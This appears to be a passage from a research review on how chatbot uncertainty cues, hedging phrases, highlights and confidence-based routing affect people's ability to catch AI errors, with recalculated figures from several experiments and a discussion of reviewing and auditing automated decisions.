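The paper gives two sets of results for right and wrong chatbot answers. The text gives estimates from the researchers' statistical model, and a table gives somewhat different figures.

| | No cue | One score | Marked steps | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
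| Wrong answers caught (text) | 48.3% | 44.9% | 48.1% | 42.7% |
| Wrong answers caught (table) | 52.8% | 43.7% | 49.4% | 41.7% |
| Right answers accepted (text) | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Right answers accepted (table) | 82.0% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 88.1% |

Shaded words lowered the catch rate by 11 points according to the table, but by only about 6 according to the text's estimates. The table's margins of error are consistent with about 1,750 judgments, more than the 1,536 that 192 people could have made. The table may include people whom the researchers excluded from the main analysis, so the text's estimates are probably more reliable.

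The effect of the cues did not depend significantly on whether the chatbot was right, so the experiment doesn't establish that shading increased agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. The simplest interpretation is that shading made people agree more with both. By the text's estimates, agreement rose by about six points for each, which would explain why accuracy stayed the same.

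If the chatbot were better, with 90% of its answers right, and people reacted as they did here, shaded words would raise final accuracy from about 79% to 84%, even though people would still miss about six more of every 100 errors.

No group did well on the wrong answers. The questions had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have caught half of the errors. The results also depend on just four wrong answers, and a different four might have given a different pattern.

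### Granularity or method?

The experiment can't show that granularity itself caused the differences, because each cue also had its own visual form and its own way of estimating uncertainty. The single score was an uncertainty estimate that the model wrote out. The model also wrote out the step scores, but software then adjusted them based on how the arguments supported or attacked the main claim. The shading used token probabilities.

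Villavicencio and colleagues argue that this choice is realistic because designers would use different methods for different levels of detail. But they also note that token probabilities can be combined into scores for steps or whole answers. An experiment that did this could vary the level of detail while keeping the method the same.

How confidence is measured may matter less for whole answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that stated confidence and token probabilities separated one model's right answers from its wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. The result does not extend to single words, whose probabilities were a poor guide to errors in the code completions.

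### Was the model too sure of itself?

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy didn't improve partly because language models are often overconfident. For the single score, their own screenshots are evidence against this explanation. The four wrong answers had stated uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right answers had 52%, 21% and 7%. Pairing each of these wrong answers with each of these right ones gives 12 pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of them.

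Rejecting every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have caught three of the four errors, but people who saw the score caught fewer than half of them. An uncertainty of 87% on a yes-or-no question was a good reason to choose the opposite answer, unlike a low score in the income experiment.

Participants may not have known how to interpret the number. Some complained that they didn't understand how the software had determined it. The display also showed uncertainty instead of confidence, so a hurried reader could mistake 87% for a good score, although the researchers did not test this.

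Overconfidence is a more plausible problem for the shaded words. The chatbot wrongly stated that spironolactone "is an FDA-approved drug for treating acne" and then gave two paragraphs of reasons. Text that follows from a mistake is predictable, as with the code that Codex began in the wrong language, so most of a wrong answer may stay pale. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) describes a similar failure in software that looks for the least confident part of a response. The software found an unsupported statement where the model's confidence dipped, but got no useful signal from a made-up cooking procedure that the model had written confidently, the kind of error that takes outside evidence to find.

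### Does unshaded text look verified?

If a display marks doubtful words, readers may assume the unmarked words are correct. This would explain why people who saw shaded words agreed more with both right and wrong answers. Some programmers had said they read code completions this way. But Villavicencio and colleagues did not measure which words people relied on. Some participants said the shading showed them where to check, while others called it "visual noise".

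An earlier experiment, reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), found the opposite effect. In it, 400 people answered two hard reasoning questions from the US law school entrance test, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group saw the less probable words in pink or red. Under the medical experiment's formula, pink would start at a shade of about 39% and red at about 63%.

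Bo and colleagues looked at people whose first answer differed from the advice. When the advice was wrong, 62% of those who saw highlights did not follow it, compared with 44% of those who saw none, a significant difference. When the advice was right, 52% followed it with highlights and 66% without, but this difference was not significant. Highlighting seems to have made people more wary of the advice in general, and final accuracy did not differ significantly.

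Several differences between the experiments could explain why one found more agreement and the other less. The people with the law school questions had already chosen an answer, so doubtful-looking advice gave them a reason to keep their own. They also saw a reminder on every page of what the colours meant, and had no slider to hide them. The researchers asked participants not to consult outside sources, so this experiment can't show how highlights affect checking.

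Marks could also show whether the web supports a claim, rather than how probable its words are. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with AI search answers on topics such as vaccines and inflation. Of the 4,927 participants, 817 saw the marks. Orange meant Google had found conflicting information or nothing relevant, and green meant it had found similar content. Some answers had both colours and others only orange.

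People trusted the marked answers less than plain AI answers and spent about five seconds less on each. Trust was lowest when all the marks were orange. People seem to have discounted the marked answers instead of looking at them more closely, which is what a warning about unsupported claims should prompt. However, Li and Aral had removed the source links from the marked answers, so participants could not easily check the claims. They also did not test whether people could tell true claims from false ones.

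### Does a diagram replace checking?

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram of marked steps as a check in itself. Those who saw the diagram were more likely to say they had based their answer on the AI (74.3%, compared with 67.5% of those who saw no cue). One said they hadn't checked because the tool seemed to summarize all the key information.

The researchers also suggest that the diagram raised people's confidence in the chatbot, but their figures conflict. In an exploratory analysis, average confidence was highest with marked steps and lowest with no cue. In the main analysis, average confidence was lowest with marked steps, and the groups did not differ significantly.

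The size of the drop in checking is also uncertain. With marked steps, the paper reports link clicks at 31.8% overall, but 11.8% when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, even though an overall rate can't be higher than both of its parts. One margin of error for link clicks in the paper's table extends past 100%, so some of these figures may count several clicks on the same answer.

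People checked less with marked steps, but the catch rate was about 48% both with marked steps and with no cue. This may be partly because they cut back on searches mainly when the answer was right. According to the table, marked steps reduced searches from 21.7% to 14.8% on right answers, but only from 33.3% to 31.6% on wrong ones. Link clicks fell sharply on both.

Checking also helped people little in this experiment. Those without a cue used the links often but still missed about half of the errors. Some links were broken, and the questions were hard for people without medical training. Even a clue on the screen could be easy to miss. The sources listed under the wrong answer about spironolactone included one called "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", and "off-label" means prescribed for a purpose the regulator has not approved.

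A second experiment also found less checking without a clear change in the catch rate. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open two evidence documents on the same page. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

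| | Certainty only | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Right verdicts used | 73% | 76% | 71% |

Both explanations significantly reduced how often people opened all the evidence, even though one gave reasons for doubt. The differences in how often people used the AI's verdicts were not significant. Nearly everyone still opened some of the evidence, which may have been enough to protect them.

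An explanation does more harm when it replaces an effective check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full articles, another the three most relevant paragraphs for each fact, and a third an AI-written explanation. The catch rates below are calculated from the paper's averages for accuracy and acceptance.

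| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per fact | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Wrong facts caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right facts accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people with the AI explanation caught far fewer errors, a statistically significant difference. Those who had the article could usually find the mistake by reading it, so an explanation could reduce the number of errors they caught much more than it could for the people who asked about medicine.

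The explanations were unusually misleading because the researchers had prompted the model to justify every fact, including the wrong ones. The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A more neutral explanation might mislead readers less. The three paragraphs also saved time, but readers still had to compare the fact with the source and decide whether it was correct.

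## Chatbot labels, percentages and hedging phrases

A chatbot can show its confidence in a whole answer with a label such as "high confidence" or a percentage below the answer, or with an opening phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied how Americans react to these cues through interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151. The team included researchers from Meta. In the experiment, high-confidence cues made both right and wrong answers seem slightly more accurate, by about the same amount.

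### What people take "confidence" to mean

The interviewees were 16 to 29 years old and used AI at least once a week. They looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects and explained what they thought its stated confidence meant. They gave at least four meanings:

- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is right
- how closely the answer follows its source
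- a sign that the AI has already checked the answer

Only the first meaning is a confidence score in the usual sense. Under the second, 85% means about a seventh of the answer is wrong, so a careful reader would look for the wrong part. Under the third, a faithful copy of an unreliable website could score 100%. The fourth gives people a reason not to check at all. One interviewee took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to check. Several people switched between meanings during the same interview.

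Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, but some objected that a percentage is vague unless someone explains where it comes from. One wanted to see 100% for anything about health, a score that a well-calibrated system could almost never show.

In the survey, 79% of chatbot users said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for games and role-playing. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways they checked answers. They more often searched the web or looked at the chatbot's sources. Only 14 of the 1,000 users said they always checked.

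### One answer per person

In the experiment, each participant spent at least 30 seconds looking at a picture of one chatbot conversation. The conversation was about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a pushed block, or dosing labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The chatbot's answer was either right or clearly wrong. In the wrong answers, the chatbot recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied the force by the block's mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high.

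Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw one of these cues:

- a label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with confident wording ("Plant experts agree") or a suggestion to double-check

Participants rated the answer's accuracy on a five-point scale before learning whether it was right. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. If the ratings roughly followed a normal distribution, this difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, so participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

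The type of cue made very little difference. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two types differed significantly in how accurate they made the answer seem. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with labels or source icons than with percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of cue no longer had a significant effect on their trust.

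The researchers also compared high and low confidence among the roughly 4,100 participants who saw either. High-confidence cues led to an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and low-confidence cues to 3.62. The effect did not depend significantly on the topic, the type of cue or whether the answer was right. If the effects of confidence and correctness simply add up, the average ratings were approximately:

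| | High-confidence cue | Low-confidence cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| Wrong answer | 3.69 | 3.54 |

A wrong answer with a high-confidence cue therefore seemed about as accurate as a right answer with a low-confidence one. Even wrong answers with low-confidence cues scored above the middle of the scale.

The researchers paired both high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the cues contained no information about which answers were right. The experiment therefore can't show whether accurate cues would have helped. It also measured only impressions and didn't require anyone to act on, check or reject an answer, so it provides no measure of how often people catch errors.

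Confident errors damaged trust most once people learned the truth. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious indicators may be safer. But some of the difference probably arose because high-confidence cues had raised people's initial trust, so it had further to fall. Cautious indicators would also make right answers less convincing.

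### "I'm not sure, but..."

An older experiment measured how people respond when a chatbot's answers contain hedging phrases. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Half of these answers were wrong.

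One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

People who saw answers without hedges were right 63.9% of the time. Those who saw first-person hedges did significantly better, at 72.8%, while those who saw impersonal hedges were right 67.9% of the time, which was not significantly better than with no hedges. People with no AI did best, at 74.2%, and took less time, which is less surprising given that the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss.

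Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they agreed with the AI. The group that saw first-person hedges was also less willing to use the system again.

An exploratory analysis separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so a person whose final answer was right when the AI was wrong had caught the error.

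| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

People with no AI were right on 64.7% of the questions that the AI got wrong, so hedges restored only part of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the wrong answers.

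The table also gives all the catch rates in the break-even formula for flags. Without hedges, people caught 33% of errors (b). With first-person hedges, they caught 52% of hedged errors (h) and 44% of unhedged ones (u). With impersonal hedges, h was 48% and u was 33%. Since u was not noticeably below b in either group, the hedges did not seem to make people less careful with unhedged answers. These estimates have wide margins of error and come from separate statistical models, but they are among the few direct measurements of u for chatbot answers.

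One reason may be that the hedges led people to check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, people spent about 23 seconds longer on hedged answers. Some participants wrote that they opened the links or searched Google because the AI seemed unsure.

### Do hedges cast doubt on right answers too?

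In Kim's experiment, accuracy rose by nine percentage points with first-person hedges. Poelitz and colleagues cite the experiment to support the common objection that hedges make people doubt everything equally. They write that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy, but the claim about accuracy contradicts Kim's results.

The first part has better support. A first-person hedge reduced the odds of acceptance, meaning the number of people who accept an answer divided by the number who don't, by about the same proportion for right and wrong answers. The odds fell from about 11.8 to 8.3 (30%) for right answers and from about 1.29 to 0.92 (29%) for wrong ones. In the table, the hedge seems to affect wrong answers more, because it raised the catch rate by 8 points and lowered acceptance of right answers by only 3. Odds make a fairer comparison because nearly everyone accepted the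 right answers, which left little room for change in percentage points. Impersonal hedges cast more doubt on right answers, reducing the odds by about 73%, compared with 47% for wrong ones.

Accuracy could still improve because half of the AI's answers were wrong. If 90% had been right and people had reacted the same way, a first-person hedge would have lowered accuracy from about 87% to 85%, and an impersonal one from about 89% to 80%. Hedging at random is a bad policy for a chatbot that is usually right, even though it helps people catch more of its errors.

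The newer experiments mostly agree. Warren's cues shifted the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. In Villavicencio's medical experiment, people who saw a single uncertainty score accepted fewer right answers but did not catch more wrong ones.

People can be more selective about which AI suggestions they accept when hedges mark the wrong ones. In Poelitz's puzzle experiment, expressions of doubt helped when the researchers placed them on the wrong moves, but not when they followed the model's own uncertainty. Models also seldom express doubt by default. The three that Poelitz and colleagues tested produced requests for clarification on at most 17% of turns.

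The exact wording also matters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on an AI when different phrases introduced its answers.

| Phrase | People relied on the AI |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

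"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differ by 32 points here, though a developer might treat them as the same level. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase received only about 25 judgments, so smaller differences may be due to chance. In Kim's experiment, by contrast, people still agreed with more than 70% of the hedged answers. Those hedges came before a full paragraph with sources, which probably made them easier to discount.

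Hedged wording can also make an answer harder to understand. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response, which varied in detail and apparent confidence. Some people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it. This was more common when the AI expressed low confidence. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed people's beliefs the most. A mild hedge could therefore make a well-written error more persuasive, though the experiment measured changes in belief, not whether people caught errors.

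### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Kim's hedges were random, but a developer could match the wording to the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people. Each participant read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

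Participants never saw the models' confidence as a number. For the exam questions, the researchers calculated it from the probabilities of the answer letters. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

In the first experiment, people read the models' ordinary explanations and generally overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. They could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' own confidence was much more informative, but the explanations didn't convey it.

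A second experiment varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and the phrase. People believed the answers more when the wording was more confident or the explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the phrase.

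The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They used only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as when a participant had read "I am not sure" and the model's confidence was low.

| AUROC | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People's estimates, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
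| People's estimates, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

People's estimates also became better calibrated. With GPT-3.5, the average gap between their estimates and how often the answers were right fell from 0.26 to 0.15. Matched wording therefore seems to give readers much of the information in a confidence score without showing a number.

Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence, though. People who did might learn to rely on the phrases more. But the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still better than with ordinary explanations.

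To produce the hedges, the researchers told the model to explain why it was not sure, which led it to make up reasons for doubt even when its answer was right. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The model correctly answered velocity, but its long low-confidence explanation suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions. A short version of the explanation ended by naming a different answer as correct.

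On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. Matched wording did not make the participants' answers more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues explain that people could better recognize a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it, the same problem as in the income experiment.

The paper doesn't report a catch rate, but its averages imply one across all the exam questions. People kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, the model had been right 39% of the time and their replacement was right 33% of the time. Since the models were right about half the time, people must have rejected about 22% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. They replaced only about 12% of the wrong answers with the correct one. Better recognition of doubtful answers would be more useful to a reviewer who can look things up or ask an expert.

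### When highlighting raises trust

Some researchers judge a display by whether it makes people trust the AI more. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) asked 104 employees of a large technology company to rate several ways of showing how well a chatbot's answer agreed with a source. Everyone saw the same answer, about films starring Beyoncé, beside a Wikipedia paragraph that contradicted about half of it.

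Participants first rated the plain answer, then versions with colours or numbers on its words or phrases. All six versions raised average trust in the AI, from 2.63 on a seven-point scale to between 3.2 and 3.6. People most liked the version that coloured every phrase, from red for false to green for true. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 208 people, again found that people preferred and trusted this design.

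More trust is not obviously a success when half of the answer is wrong. The rise came mainly from the 87 participants who had rated the plain answer's accuracy at 4 or below. They may have credited the AI for pointing out its own errors. Trust fell among the other 17, who had thought the answer fairly accurate. Do and colleagues see this pattern as evidence that the highlights help people adjust their trust.

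The pattern is in the right direction, but part of it could be a statistical artefact, because people who happen to give an unusually high first rating tend to give a lower one next time, and vice versa. Everyone also saw the plain answer first, so the order may have contributed to the rise. The researchers wrote the scores by hand and made them correct, so no highlight misled anyone. They did not measure whether people found more errors.

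The same participants also rated two displays that linked the answer to passages in the source. Both raised trust, to 3.40 with reference numbers and 3.23 with highlighted passages. But participants found the answer's accuracy harder to judge with these displays, rating ease at 3.81 on average, compared with 4.29 without them. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a catch rate.

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested ways of handling less factual content with 148 people and found that two strategies, "opaque" and "ambiguity", earned more trust than the others. The paper discusses hiding content that is probably less factual as a way to build trust. Removing real errors would help readers, but reviewers can't check a deletion they can't see, and any errors the system was confident about would remain.

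One experiment on highlights, *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), did report what happened with wrong answers. A model highlighted the facts in its answer that it had taken from the question. With the highlights, people with limited time recognized right answers faster and more accurately, but when the model was wrong, the highlights tended to convince them that it was right.

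## Fact-checking: using confidence to decide what people review

Most of the cues described so far appeared on output that people were going to review anyway, but software can also use confidence to decide what people review. In *routing*, the software accepts the AI's answer when confidence is high and sends the other items to a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested routing in an online fact-checking experiment. Routing was more accurate than showing people the AI's prediction on every statement, and it took less than half as much of their time. But nobody checked the statements that the AI got wrong with high confidence.

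### Calculating which cases to automate

A designer can automate a decision or delegate it to a person. If a person decides, the designer can show them the AI's prediction, blur it or withhold it. These options combine in far too many ways to test each one, so Agarwal and colleagues measure how accurate people are at each level of AI confidence and calculate the best policy from those measurements.

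Suppose a well-calibrated AI gives a statement the probability x of being true. Software that follows the AI will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person who sees x and then decides will be right with some other probability, V(x). The best achievable accuracy for that statement is

W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}.

The software should delegate the statement if V(x) is the largest of the three and automate it otherwise. Someone who used the AI's probability perfectly would be at least as accurate as the AI, because they could always follow its judgment. Automation can therefore raise accuracy only where people use the probability badly.

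The shape of V also determines whether to show exact probabilities. A display could give 50% for one statement and 90% for another, or blur them by giving 70% for both. Exact figures are better if the average of V(0.5) and V(0.9) is higher than V(0.7), which is always true if V is convex (curves upwards). Blurring could be better if people stopped making an effort whenever they saw a high number.

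Economists call V a *sufficient statistic* because the designer needs no other information about people's knowledge, biases or effort. This assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability on the screen, not on its wording or on which other cases the software automates.

### How people used the AI's predictions

The statements came from a database based on Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access. The researchers calibrated the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false" against the known answers. Participants saw a statement with the AI's probability, could search the web, and entered their own probability that the statement was true before learning the answer. Each correct judgment earned 35 cents, and accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning $20.

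In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. They did better than the AI when its probability was 50%, getting about 62% right. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had followed it, so they must have overruled more right predictions than wrong ones. The paper's main results don't include a catch rate.

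People moved too little towards the AI's prediction, mainly because they were too sure of their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In a simple model that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to the data, people combined the two sources roughly like this:

log odds of the estimate = 0.8 × log odds from the AI + 1.6 × log odds from their own information.

If the two sources are independent and true and false statements are equally common, both weights should be 1. Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true and a person's own research suggests 30%. Weights of 1 give a combined estimate of 63%, but the weights above give 44%, so the person wrongly overrules the AI. An earlier study of radiologists found weights of 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for their own reading, so their main mistake was giving the AI too little weight.

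People also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. A comparison with people who saw no predictions suggests that this wasn't just because confident predictions came with easier statements. For statements that the AI rated above 75%, showing the prediction cut the average time by 7 seconds and the use of outside sources by about 11 percentage points. For statements rated between 25% and 75%, it cut the average time by only a second.

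The researchers estimate that this loss of effort did little damage to the quality of people's own information. The effect was clearest for statements that the AI rated below 25%, where the share that people would have judged correctly from their own information fell by 2.7 points. But these estimates combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Skipping a web search does little harm when the AI is right, as it usually is when its confidence is high, but a search may be the only way for people to find out that the AI is wrong.

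### The best policy

In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged eight statements under each of five policies. The table compares their accuracy with the predictions from the first stage. The times count each automated statement as taking no time.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Average time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the prediction on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 s |
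| Automate confident cases, show no predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 s |
| People decide everything, exact prediction shown | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 s |
| People decide everything, one of three levels shown | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 s |
| People decide everything, no prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 s |

The best policy let the AI decide alone on statements it rated below 33% or above 69%, and left the rest to people. It was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than showing people predictions on every statement, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Both differences were statistically significant. Showing people the AI's prediction on the statements left to them raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not significant, because a prediction near 50% gives people little information. The three-level display, which showed only 24%, 57% or 81%, worked as well as exact percentages.

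The expected results were mostly close to the actual ones. The largest error was for people who saw no predictions, who did better than expected. Statements the AI was confident about were probably a little easier for people too, which breaks the assumption behind V.

### Confident errors that nobody sees

One objection to this policy is that it leaves no one to catch the AI's confident errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about routing by confidence. The published averages imply that roughly 9 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 statements were on automated statements, where no person could catch them.

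Automation reduces u to zero in the break-even formula for flags, so routing raises the catch rate only if f is greater than b/h. With the invented values from the first section (b = 0.4 and h = 0.8), more than half of the errors would have to reach a person, and about two thirds did here.

A better AI could fail this test. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which was right on 86.4% of the statements with web search. The best policy would delegate 13.9% of statements to people and get 86.7% right overall, while showing people every prediction would get 83.0% right. The AI's error rate on the delegated statements must be between 31% and 50%. Per 100 statements, people would therefore review 4 to 7 of its 14 errors, leaving between half and two thirds unreviewed. These figures assume that people would respond to the new model as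 they did to GPT-4o in 2024. Some of the errors are also not real. The researchers checked 20 and found that 12 were due to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

One reply is that people were poor at reviewing confident cases anyway, since they spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. That is a good argument for automation if both mistakes do equal harm. Let a be the AI's chance of being right, c the share of its errors that a reviewer would catch, and r the share of right answers that the reviewer would reject. If a missed error does K times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer, review reduces harm when

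(1 − a)·c·K > a·r.

For example, suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer would catch 30% of its errors and reject 5% of its right answers. In 100 cases, the reviewer would catch 1.5 errors and reject 4.75 right answers. Review is still worthwhile if a missed error is more than about three times as harmful as a rejected right answer. A designer could therefore send items with a high severity rating to a person however confident the AI is.

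Another option is to send a small random sample of the automated cases to a reviewer, who answers without seeing the AI's answer. Auditing 5% of cases can correct at most 5% of the errors among them, so audits are mainly useful for measuring the error rate. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen cases and find no errors, the designer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. But if auditors catch only half of the errors, the measured rate will be half the true one, so audits need more time and better reviewers than routine work.

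Audits also help keep the confidence scores accurate. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate an AI as the data change, but this requires cases with known answers. Routing alone provides no human answers for cases where the AI is confident, so a new kind of confident error could go unnoticed for a long time. None of the experiments in this section tested audits.

### Routing on other tasks

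Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested routing on 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgments that agreed. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual participants and 80.6% for a majority vote of about five people per sentence.

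The researchers sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the people's majority vote was right on 71.3%. In a later round, which earlier participants could join, people judged the same sentences after being shown the AI's search results and selected quotations. The error counts below are calculated from the published accuracies.

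| | Errors on the 280 uncertain sentences | Errors on the 1,638 confident sentences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 111 | 125 | 87.7% |
| Routing, people without help | 80 | 125 | 89.3% |
| Routing, people with evidence | 43 | 125 | 91.3% |

Routing sent 15% of the sentences to people, and those sentences contained 47% of the AI's errors. When people had evidence, they removed more than half of the errors in the sentences they reviewed. About three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that no person had seen. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it gave among the best results on the same sentences they used to measure the gain from routing, so the gain looks slightly larger than it would be on new sentences.

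Two follow-ups, also led by Jain, found much less benefit on a wider range of tasks. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People rarely had the knowledge to correct the AI, and its confidence was similar on right and wrong answers, so the software could not use it to determine when to ask them.

In the newer follow-up, Shi and colleagues collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, deceptive chatbot conversations and unsafe plans by AI agents. The majority answer of three people was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Software that always chose the correct answer when either was right would have reached 78.0%, so there was more room for improvement than in the earlier study.

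The routing methods they tested fell far short of this. On average, they were 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone, even though the researchers picked the best-performing rule for each set-up after seeing the test results. The models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Rescaling the scores improved their calibration but not, reliably, their discrimination. Routing by the content of the question found more of the cases where people could correct the AI, but it also overruled more of the AI's right answers.

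A second AI would be a weaker check than a person, because Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated more strongly with each other (0.60) than either model's did with people's (0.41).

### What to show people on uncertain cases

Routing leaves people with the cases where the AI's advice is least reliable. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help on the 280 uncertain sentences, giving each kind to a separate group of people.

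Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy. People who had this help did not see the AI's verdict. When the verdict was right, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did not mislead them.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than they were without help. This happened with or without a confidence score. Showing a verdict and a confidence score without evidence also significantly lowered the catch rate. The scores in this comparison were fairly well calibrated and all 62% or lower, but people still followed wrong verdicts.

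When the researchers repeated the test with the same pool of participants, who by then had more practice, people without help had improved and showing evidence no longer made a significant difference. People who saw the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than people without help.

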